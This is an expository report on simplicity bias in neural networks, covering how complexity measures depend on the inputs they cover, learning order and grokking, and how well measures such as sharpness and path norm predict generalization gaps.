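A claim about simplicity bias should therefore specify the encoding along with the network and the complexity measure. For Boolean functions, this includes what the input bits stand for and, if the measure is LZ complexity, the order in which the truth table lists the inputs. For language models, it includes how the tokenizer splits the relevant text in both the input and the output. If there is another reasonable encoding, repeating the measurement with it directly tests whether the ranking depends on the encoding.

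Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated how the models they tested split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

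## Is a function simple on the data or on every possible input?

Even after we fix the encoding, the value of a complexity measure depends on which inputs it covers. Suppose a data set of seven-bit strings contains only 0000000 and 1111111. Copying a single bit, AND, majority and parity all output 0 on the string of zeros and 1 on the string of ones, so any measure computed only from these outputs gives all four the same score. However, their average sensitivities over all 128 inputs range from 0.11 for AND to 7 for parity.

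A measure computed only at the data points can still depend on the function's outputs elsewhere, which is easy to miss. Suppose we count the single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over the two strings in the data. Majority scores 0, because one flip never changes the majority of seven equal bits. The copied bit scores 1 and parity scores 7. AND scores 3.5, since no flip changes its output at 0000000 and all seven do at 1111111. AND had the lowest sensitivity over the whole domain, but here both majority and the copied bit score lower. Every flip leads to a string outside the data, such as 1110111, so these scores depend on outputs that the data do not determine.

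### Averaging over the data or over all inputs

Many function-space measures average a local quantity c(f, x), such as the number of flips that change the output at x:

C(f) = Σ p(x) · c(f, x)

Here p(x) is the weight given to input x. Average sensitivity weights every input equally. The alternative is to weight each input by how often it occurs in the data.

Hahn and colleagues argue that when the inputs are sentences, complexity should be measured on the data distribution. A string such as "a boring, witty, seductive movie" rarely occurs in real reviews, so a classifier's output on it hardly affects how difficult the task is. To measure how much one word matters, they therefore consider only replacements that fit the rest of the sentence, which they generate with a language model, and calculate how much the label varies across them. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the model replaced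 one adjective only with words that kept the review positive, so the sensitivity to that word was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included both "beautiful" and "bleak", and the sensitivity was about 0.6. Our four functions tie again under this definition, because the only change that stays within the two-string data set is to replace all seven bits at once, and that changes every function's output.

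A drawback of weighting by the data is that the score then depends on the data as well as the function. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* with f(x) = x³ sin(x) and g(x) = x. Over a wide range, f oscillates with growing amplitude while g is a straight line. But between −0.01 and 0.01, f never exceeds about 10⁻⁸, so it is practically constant, and any measure based on slope ranks it as simpler than g.

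A related gap separates two common measures of smoothness. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define geometric complexity as the average squared slope of the network's scores at the data points:

GC(f, D) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖∇f(x)‖², summed over x in D

The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, not just at the data points. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees low geometric complexity, but low geometric complexity doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. Dherin and colleagues note that a network can have gentle slopes at every data point and a very steep slope elsewhere.

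### Why nobody measures an image classifier everywhere

A computer can check all 128 seven-bit inputs almost instantly. A CIFAR-10 image, however, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number takes one of 256 levels, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) point out in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that we could not collect enough samples to calculate the frequencies of a function on this space. Exact averages of the squared slope have the same problem, so researchers estimate them at training points, as *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) explains.

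We can still estimate some averages over all possible images by drawing a few thousand at random and averaging over those. But almost every random image looks like television static, so the estimate describes how the network responds to static. Random sampling is also a poor way to estimate a maximum such as the Lipschitz constant, because the sample may miss the region where the function is steepest.

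### Sensitivity near training images and away from them

Novak and colleagues measured how much the choice of inputs matters for trained networks. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and followed three kinds of ellipse through the space of images. The first was random and almost certainly passes nowhere near a real digit. The second passed through three training images of different digits, and the third passed through three images of the same digit.

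Along each curve they recorded the Jacobian norm and the transition count. The Jacobian norm combines the slopes of all the predicted class probabilities with respect to all the pixels, so it measures the typical effect of a tiny random change to the image. The transition count is the number of times a hidden unit switches on or off along the curve. The slope of a ReLU network changes at these switches.

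The Jacobian norm and the number of transitions both dropped sharply near the training images and stayed roughly level along the random ellipses. Both were also lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Part of the drop in the Jacobian norm may only reflect the network's confidence, because a predicted probability close to 0 or 1 has little room to change. Confidence can't explain the drop in transitions, which don't depend on the probabilities. A network can therefore be much simpler around its training data than over random inputs, and an average over random inputs would miss this.

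However, a measure taken near the data is not always useful. Among 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, the Jacobian norm at test images correlated with the generalization gap, but the transition count near test images generally did not. Larger networks have more units that can switch, so the count partly reflects size. A low Jacobian norm at an image also does not guarantee that the network classifies it correctly. Some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, as we would expect when a network is confidently wrong.

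### Lines between data points

Besides the data and the whole domain, a third choice of inputs is the straight lines between data points, which Teney and colleagues used to measure total variation. Each line starts and ends in the data, but the points in between are outside it. For example, an even blend of a cat photo and a truck photo does not look like a real photograph.

Even the choice of lines can change whether more accurate networks look simpler. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues drew lines between held-out images and calculated how much of the variation in the network's output came from high frequencies. Among six models trained on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones had a smaller high-frequency share on lines within a class, which makes them simpler there, but a larger share on lines between classes. This makes sense for a classifier, which should give steady answers within a class and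 change its answer abruptly at the boundary.

*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures complexity along lines through the input space, by counting the separate stretches of each line on which the predicted label stays the same. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. For each of three architectures, the average count had a correlation of 0.98 with the generalization gap. Counting regions in the whole input space could give a very different result, because two images with the same label can lie in separate regions on a line and still be connected by a path that leaves the line. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which, under certain conditions, each class formed a single connected region. A whole-space count could not distinguish one such network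 from another.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* uses the same kind of line for its effective degree. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote it, wanted to describe a network by a polynomial, but a polynomial of degree 3 in 3,072 pixel values has about 4.8 billion terms. On a line it has four. They take two data points x₁ and x₂, evaluate the network at points αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ for α between 0 and 1, and fit

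P(α) = Σ cₖ Tₖ(2α − 1)

where Tₖ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k, a standard curve that crosses zero k times. The effective degree is

ED = Σ k · |cₖ|

averaged over many pairs of points. Unlike ordinary degree, this score barely changes when a high-degree term has a tiny coefficient. A normalized version divides by Σ |cₖ|, so that multiplying all the outputs by a constant does not change the score.

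We can apply the formula to the line from 0000000 to 1111111, using each function's own polynomial for its values at fractional inputs. At a fraction t of the way along, the copied bit then equals t and AND equals t⁷. The effective degree is 0.50 for the copied bit, 1.09 for both majority and parity, and 1.47 for AND, so functions that agree at both ends can have different effective degrees along the line. AND ranks as the most complex of the four because it stays near 0 for most of the line and then rises steeply. All four have the same number of regions, since each crosses one half exactly once. A trained network could take other values between the two strings, because a Boolean function doesn't determine the outputs at fractional inputs.

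Zhang and colleagues prove that restricting polynomials to lines preserves the order of their degrees if the data fill some region of the input space. Real images may not meet this condition. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two pixel values that are always equal in the data. The function (x₁ − x₂)⁵ + x₁ has degree 5, but it reduces to x₁ on every line between data points, so its measured degree is 1. Similarly, a network could be complicated in directions in which the data never vary, and measurements along lines between data points would miss this.

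Effective degree nevertheless correlated strongly with the generalization gap in their experiments. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the same 27 settings that Li and colleagues used, and averaged each over three random seeds. The correlation was at least 0.94, higher than for ordinary or adaptive sharpness when they took the best-scoring variant of each measure. The weight norm correlated negatively with the gap.

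They also compared CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective degree again rose with the generalization gap, while both kinds of sharpness fell. They analyzed models trained with mixup separately. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions, so it directly pushes the output towards a straight line on the paths where effective degree is measured.

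To test whether this success depends on using real images, Zhang and colleagues replaced the end points of the lines with images of random pixels. For the ResNet18 models, the correlation with the generalization gap became only slightly weaker. One possible reason is that the 27 networks differ only in three training settings, which may raise or lower complexity everywhere at once. But real images mattered when effective degree was used as a penalty during training. With real images as end points, the penalty raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. With random pixels, the gain disappeared and accuracy was 87.3%. Predicting the gap among similar networks may thus work with almost any inputs, but improving accuracy required simplicity near the data.

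### Typical inputs and rare ones

Rare inputs have little effect on ordinary test error. If two functions differ only on a set of inputs that has probability ε, their error rates can differ by at most ε, however much they disagree there. So when predicting test error, it is reasonable to weight inputs by how often they occur.

The same weighting makes it easy to miss differences between functions on rare inputs. Suppose we add 1000000 to the two-string data set, and it appears with probability 1 in 10,000. Parity and a copy of the first bit output 1 on it, while AND and majority output 0. A data-weighted measure gives this string a weight of only 0.0001, and a random test set of 10,000 strings has about a 37% chance of not containing it.

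Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained networks on joined pictures of digits and photographs, like those of Teney and colleagues. Ordinary training and training with the effective-degree penalty both gave about 99.9% accuracy. In both cases, accuracy fell to about 48% when they randomized the digits and did not change when they randomized the photographs. A rule based on the digit and a rule based on the photograph give the same outputs on the original data, so we cannot conclude from low complexity on that data that a network has learned the more useful rule.

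A whole-domain measure can sometimes predict what happens on unseen inputs. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, consider a majority vote among three voters, each coded as 1 or −1, in which the first two never both vote −1 in training. The true function is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

which has degree 3. Because at least one of x₁ and x₂ is always 1 in training, the degree-2 polynomial

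(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

fits the training data equally well. The two differ when the first two voters both choose −1. If the third votes 1, the true majority is −1, but the degree-2 polynomial gives 1.

Abbe and colleagues proved that, of all the functions that fit the training data, certain simple networks learn the one that puts the least weight on high-degree terms. The theorems apply only when the target depends on a small number of the inputs. In experiments, transformers that read the whole input at once tended to learn the same function, but this tendency was weaker with very large learning rates and in some other architectures.

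On the strings 0000000 and 1111111, with bits coded as −1 and 1, their rule selects the average of the seven bits, which has degree 1 and is not one of our four functions. Rounding that average to the nearer of −1 and 1 gives majority, which has degree 7. Measured by degree, the network's numerical output is therefore simple but its label is complex.

There is no general rule about whether networks become more complicated far from the data. Novak and colleagues found higher sensitivity on random curves than near training digits. But *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found on eight data sets that predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. That constant was often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes another possibility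 for ReLU networks, which divide the input space into pieces and are linear on each. No data points constrain the outermost pieces, so a slope at the edge of the data can continue indefinitely.

Averaging over every possible image would not tell us how a network trained on photographs behaves on a particular new kind of input, such as sketches. Sketches and photographs are both rare among random patterns of pixels, so a uniform average gives them almost no weight. We have to measure the network's behavior on sketches directly.

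## Can the order in which a network learns define simplicity?

Under another proposal, one pattern is simpler than another if a network learns it earlier in training. The measures so far instead score a network or a function at a single moment. Let T(f) be the first training step at which a network gets the pattern f right to within a chosen tolerance. Researchers can compare T for several patterns within one run, or train a new network on each pattern. Either way, defining T doesn't require choosing a programming language, and anyone who can train a network can measure T.

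The proposal owes its appeal to experiments in which networks learned patterns in an order that looked simple by some other standard.

### What networks learn first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points of a curve made by adding ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. Rahaman and colleagues called this tendency spectral bias.

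They found signs of it on MNIST too, where they added a wave to the target labels. A slow wave made the network worse at predicting the clean labels of new images, but a fast wave hardly affected its best score, because the network fitted the true labels before the wave.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a half-trained network's success a linear classifier could explain. Equal accuracy is not enough, since two classifiers can be right about different examples. Let Y be the true label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is how much F adds for someone who already knows L. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for:

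μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first did as well as the linear classifier, μ was 80% of I(F; Y). Any two decent classifiers overlap somewhat. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, μ is about 24% of I(F; Y). The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with a random classifier as informative as the linear one, and got 31%. This comparison somewhat favors the linear classifier, because for this task they had picked the linear classifier that best matched the half-trained network.

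After that point μ stayed level while the network went on to fit all its training data. Small convolutional networks with two, four and six layers went through a similar sequence of stages, though the stages were less clearly separated. Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that SGD learns functions of increasing complexity, but wrote that the correct measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights.

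A third line of work looks at the statistics of the data. First-order statistics of a set of images are the average value of each pixel, and second-order statistics also describe how pairs of pixels vary together. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on synthetic copies that matched only some of these statistics. Early in training, the two groups did about equally well on real images.

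In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited CIFAR-10 images as little as possible to make the averages and pairwise statistics of one class match those of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10% expected by chance. They also generated images that shared only the low-order statistics of each class and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images with first-order statistics than on those with second-order statistics. By the end of training, accuracy on these generated images had fallen, often below chance.

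This decline is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks retain the linear classifier they learn first. That finding comes from tests on real images, where a network can keep getting the same examples right while coming to rely on different features.

For language models, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of tokens and so on. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights, on random text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or pairs. The loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps and rose until about step 1,000. It then fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the statistics of a passage from the passage itself.

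Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later found spectral bias in modern image classifiers, and *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports it under training methods other than ordinary gradient descent. According to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), image-generating networks also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this order as established.

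Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that spectral bias and the bias towards low-order statistics are distinct, because spectral bias concerns the waves that make up the learned function, while the other concerns the data. They suggest that the real bias may be towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes those patterns low-order and low-frequency.

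### Why training fits some patterns faster

With squared loss and a network whose outputs change almost linearly with its weights, the learning order follows from a short calculation. Let r be the vector of the network's errors on the training inputs, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJᵀr. Multiplying this by J gives the resulting change in the outputs, −ηJJᵀr. The matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel. Each entry of K measures how much a weight change that raises the output on one training input also raises the output on another. Each step therefore turns the errors r into (I − ηK)r, where I is the identity matrix.

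An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λᵢ. If aᵢ is the size of the error along eigenvector i, then after t steps

aᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ aᵢ(0) ≈ e^(−ηλᵢt) aᵢ(0)

The approximation holds when ηλᵢ is small. The same factor explains why adding sines and cosines to the inputs helps networks learn high frequencies.

Take the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with two training inputs, (2, 1) with target 3 and (1, 2) with target 1. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are the inputs, so K has 5s on the diagonal and 4s elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. An error along (1, 1) is an error in the average of the two outputs, and an error along (1, −1) is an error in their difference.

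If training starts from zero weights with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error in the average by 0.1 and the error in the difference by 0.9. After one step the outputs are 1.9 and 1.7. Their average, 1.8, is already close to the correct value of 2, but the model barely distinguishes the two inputs. The error in the difference takes 22 steps to shrink by the same factor of ten.

The model learns the average first because the two inputs are similar, so a weight change that raises one output also raises the other. For the same reason, networks tend to learn slow waves, which give neighboring inputs similar outputs, before fast ones. If we recode the two inputs as (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the eigenvalues swap and the model learns the difference first.

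Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training in very wide networks decomposes along the kernel's eigenfunctions in this way. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, smoother patterns are easier to learn. In ordinary networks the kernel changes during training, so the calculation is only a guide.

A network may also be unable to learn some frequencies even though it can learn higher ones. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that learning time grows with the square of the frequency, but that networks with one hidden layer and no biases cannot represent odd frequencies above one. Because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, such a network computes a linear function plus one that gives opposite inputs the same output. On a circle, it can learn a wave with four cycles but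 not one with three. Adding biases removes this limitation.

### When the claim becomes circular

If we define complexity as T, the claim that training learns simple patterns first means that training learns first whatever it learns first. This would be true even of a learner that memorized random labels before finding any regularity. Defining complexity by the probability that a process selects a function led to the same problem.

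The circularity is easier to miss when spectral bias is described in terms of kernels. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as faster learning along the eigenfunctions that have larger eigenvalues under a "suitable" operator. If that operator is the network's own kernel and the steps are small, the claim follows from the algebra above and no experiment could refute it. The claim can fail if we instead fix the waves in advance, as it does for the three-cycle wave.

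The original experiments avoid this problem because each measured simplicity on a scale that does not depend on learning time: frequency, closeness to a linear classifier, or the order of a statistic. They could therefore have found that networks learn complex patterns before simple ones. But each result supports a claim only about the scale it used, and the scales do not combine into one measure.

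Theory can supply an independent measure too. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed the "leap" of a function. To find it, write the function as a polynomial, add the terms one at a time in the best possible order, and record the largest number of new inputs that any term brings in. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3, though both have degree 3. Their conjecture is that if a function depends on only a few of d inputs, a fully connected network trained by SGD learns it in a time that grows roughly as

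d^max(leap, 2)

With 100 inputs, this is about 10,000 for the sum and 1,000,000 for the single product, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If we add many irrelevant inputs to our four seven-bit functions, the copied bit, AND and majority each have a leap of 1, and parity has a leap of 7.

We can calculate the leap without training anything, so the conjecture makes a real prediction, but it does not extend to every architecture. The LSTMs described earlier learned the parity of 40 bits, which has a leap of 40, but failed to generalize on the parity of four bits, which has a leap of 4. If the conjecture is right, T is also ambiguous, because it depends on what else the network is learning. A network would learn x₁x₂x₃ quickly as part of the sum but slowly on its own.

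### The same pattern at different speeds

T can change even when the pattern and the architecture stay the same. In the two-input example, raising the learning rate to 0.21 makes each step overshoot the correct average. Each step now multiplies the error in the average by −0.89 and the error in the difference by 0.79, so the model learns the difference faster. T also depends on the starting weights. If they are (1, −1), the difference is correct before training begins, but the average is 0 instead of 2.

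How common a feature is also affects when a network learns it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained MLPs to report several features of 32 input bits. Some features simply copied one bit. One of these bits was 1 in half the examples, and another was 1 in only a tenth. Both features are equally simple by every function-space measure in this report that weights all inputs equally, but the network learns the common one earlier because, they explain, it in effect receives more gradient updates.

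They also reversed the usual order directly. An MLP trained on a single bit and a four-bit parity together learned the single bit almost at once. When they first trained the network on the parity alone until it had mastered it, and only then added the single bit, it learned the parity first.

A feature learned early does not necessarily dominate the final network. In one image experiment, ResNets learned color fastest and shape slowest, yet shape accounted for more of the variation in the networks' internal signals. *Representation biases* (2025) likewise notes that reversing the learning order narrows the gap between easy and hard features, but that learning order does not fully explain the gap.

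A feature's strength in the input also affects how quickly a network learns it. In a linear model with non-overlapping features, doubling the size of a feature multiplies its eigenvalue by four, so training with small steps fits it four times as fast. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the ease of extracting a feature its availability, and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. They embedded two features in inputs of 100 numbers. One predicted the label 90% of the time, and the other predicted it 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude. Networks with ReLU layers relied on the higher-amplitude feature more than an optimal classifier would, and the excess was larger in deeper networks.

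They measured which features the trained networks used, not the order in which the networks learned them. Linear networks showed little of this bias, although amplifying a feature speeds up its learning in a linear model as well, so an advantage early in training need not last. Availability is also hard to separate from the data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label.

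The order in which one network learns may not predict the order in others. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested a related idea by comparing how accurately different models separated pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with more classes. The models' rankings of the pairs always correlated positively, but sometimes only weakly. The distance between class averages, which depends only on the data, explained almost none of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.058). These rankings concern final accuracy rather than learning order, though in one ResNet the harder pair was also slower to fit.

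### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training data first and finds the general rule much later. Lyu, Jin and colleagues reproduced this in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) for addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs. After a million steps, it got every training example right, but its accuracy on the other pairs was close to chance. After about ten million steps, that accuracy jumped to 100%.

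The rule that the network found late fits in one line of code, while listing the 3,764 training answers takes about 25,000 bits, at 6.6 bits each. T therefore ranks memorization as simpler, while description length ranks the rule as simpler. The contrast is less clear under Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program could also reproduce the memorizing network by repeating the first million steps of training from the same random seed. Researchers instead measure how far they can compress the trained weights.

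DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tracked the complexity of transformers during training on arithmetic modulo 113. They rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with a standard program. The compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized. When they compressed the raw weights instead, the size stayed nearly constant, because most of it came from random noise in the starting weights and the training process. Networks without regularization stayed complex and never generalized, whereas Lyu and colleagues' simpler network did eventually generalize without weight decay, but gradually.

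Other measures give conflicting results for the same transition. On division modulo 97, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* reports that effective degree rose during memorization, peaked near the transition and then fell. The weight norm rose throughout, so by that measure the network was more complex after finding the rule than before. Sharpness gave no clear signal.

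### Was memorization simpler at the time?

A defender of the proposal can reply that memorization was simpler by some other measure, one that suits the early stage of training. Lyu and colleagues' theory makes this reply precise. Suppose that training starts from weights scaled up by a large factor α, with a small weight decay λ. When the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like its linear approximation at the start. Among the fits available to that approximation, it finds the one that needs the smallest change in the weights. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the scale of the weights to αe^(−λt), which reaches 1 at

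t = (1/λ) log α

Around this time the linear approximation breaks down, and training moves towards a fit with a small overall norm. Halving the weight decay or raising α from 10 to 100 doubles the time before this happens. In the experiments on modular addition, weaker decay and larger starting weights did delay the jump in accuracy.

On this account, each phase favors solutions that are simple by its own measure. We can test this if we fix the early measure before looking at the results. We can calculate the linear approximation's fit from the starting weights and the training data, then check whether the memorizing network gives the same wrong answers as that fit on new inputs. The theory also implies that the sequence can reverse when the early fit is the one that generalizes. Lyu and colleagues built such a data set for a very simple network, which first reached perfect test accuracy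 and then suddenly lost much of it, a result they called "misgrokking". This is good evidence that the early measure is more than an after-the-fact explanation. But the measure depends on the starting weights, so it cannot rank functions by simplicity independently of them.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats speed and efficiency as separate properties, so it doesn't need to call memorization simple. The network learns to memorize quickly, while the general solution is slower to learn but more efficient, which roughly means that it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. The researchers predicted that a network that had already found the rule would return to memorizing if they continued training it on a small enough data set, and their experiments confirmed this. The result makes sense because a table of answers gets shorter as the number of examples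 falls, while the rule stays the same length. In those runs the network learned the rule first and memorized later, which reverses the order in ordinary grokking.

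## Do complexity measures predict which networks generalize?

If simplicity helps explain why networks generalize, networks that score lower on a suitable complexity measure should tend to have smaller generalization gaps. To test this, researchers train many networks to fit their training data about equally well, rank them once by the measure and once by the gap, and compare the rankings.

The usual statistic for the comparison is again Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks counts as 1 if the network with the higher score also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs is τ. Suppose three networks have gaps of 5%, 10% and 20% and scores of 1, 3 and 2. The measure orders two of the three pairs correctly, so τ = (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the right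 order.

### Varying one setting at a time

A single τ can mislead when the networks differ in many ways. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and at random when their depths are equal. Deeper networks generalized better in their experiments, so this measure would score a respectable τ of 0.362.

They therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the designer chooses, such as depth or learning rate. They varied seven hyperparameters and tried three values of each, which gives 3⁶ = 729 groups of three networks that differ only in depth. The average τ over these groups is ψ for depth. Averaging over all seven hyperparameters gives

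Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

The imaginary depth measure does well on one hyperparameter and no better than chance on the other six, so its Ψ cannot exceed 1/7, or about 0.14. Jiang and colleagues report a value of 0.11.

### Forty measures on thousands of networks

The main experiment trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer (3⁷ = 2,187 combinations). Five repetitions and additional networks trained on SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01. If it had stopped after a fixed number of steps, networks that train quickly would have fitted the data more closely, and the loss alone would have predicted the generalization gap. Even the small remaining differences in loss had a τ of 0.149 with the gap.

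| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ | τ when only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Variance of gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.141 |
| Fisher-Rao measure | 0.078 | 0.154 | −0.553 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
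| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 |

Magnitude-aware sharpness resembles worst-case adaptive sharpness, but it measures the smallest perturbation that raises the training error to 10%. The Fisher-Rao measure is a norm that emphasizes the weights that most influence the network's predictions. The spectral bound multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a signal. For the benchmark in the last row, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by the true gap plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

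Ranking networks by sharpness ordered about 74% of pairs correctly, and ranking them by path norm about 69%. On Ψ, sharpness scored higher than the noisy version of the true generalization gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues found almost no relationship between a similar measure and generalization in vision transformers and BERT, so sharpness may not predict generalization beyond small convolutional networks trained from random weights.

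The spectral bound ordered only 23% of pairs correctly. Reversing its sign would give it the strongest overall correlation of any complexity measure in the table, but it would also mean that more complex networks generalize better, which is the opposite of what simplicity bias is supposed to explain.

### When only depth varies

Much of the spectral bound's failure comes from depth. The networks had 6, 12 or 24 convolutional layers. If every layer could double a signal, the product of the layers' spectral norms would be 2⁶ = 64 for the shallowest networks and 2²⁴, or about 17 million, for the deepest. Since the deeper networks generalized better, a measure that grows with depth tends to rank them in the wrong order.

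The path norm and the Fisher-Rao measure also disagree sharply when only depth varies. The path norm ranks the networks almost perfectly, scoring 0.934, while the Fisher-Rao measure scores −0.553. They can disagree even though the Fisher-Rao measure is a lower bound on the path norm, because a lower bound need not preserve order. For example, two networks with path norms of 10 and 5 could have Fisher-Rao values of 2 and 4.

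When only weight decay varies, the Fisher-Rao measure does better than the path norm (0.551 versus 0.338). So which measure is better depends on which setting varies, and any overall score depends on the mix of settings in the collection. Effective degree's high correlation with the generalization gap may also depend on the settings varied, because it came from ResNets that differed only in learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

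The results also depend on the kind of data. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (Vakanski and Xian, 2021) tested 25 measures on networks that classify breast tumors in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. The networks had two to eight blocks, with 20 networks trained at each depth. Flatness measures and the path norm were again the most consistent, but some spectral measures now correlated positively with the generalization gap.

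Their study also shows that how well a measure seems to work depends on what it is supposed to predict. In one experiment they ended training once the error on held-out images stopped improving. The shallowest networks then did poorly even on their training data, so they had a high test error but a small gap between training and test error. As depth increased, the gap grew and the test error fell. A measure that rises with depth would therefore predict the gap well but test error poorly. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network until it fitted the data, so that the gap and the test error were nearly the same.

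### Averages and worst cases

Ψ is an average, so it can hide settings in which a measure fails completely. To find such failures, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It grouped the pairs into environments, each of which compares two configurations that differ in one respect, such as depths of 2 and 3. Ten training runs of each configuration gave 100 pairs per environment. A measure's sign error in an environment is the share of these pairs that it orders wrongly, excluding pairs whose difference in generalization is too small to distinguish from noise. Its robust sign error is its highest sign error in any environment.

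Every measure had at least one environment in which it ordered all the pairs wrongly. Judged by its worst environment, no measure did better than a coin flip, which orders about half the pairs wrongly in any environment.

The worst-case comparison with a coin flip is less damning than it sounds, because a coin flip has an expected sign error of 50% in every environment. The number of weights, for example, is the same for all ten runs of a configuration, so when depth changes, it orders all 100 pairs of runs in the same direction. If one of the two depths always generalizes better, this measure's sign error must be either 0% or 100%. Such a measure can beat a coin flip in the worst case only if it is right in every environment.

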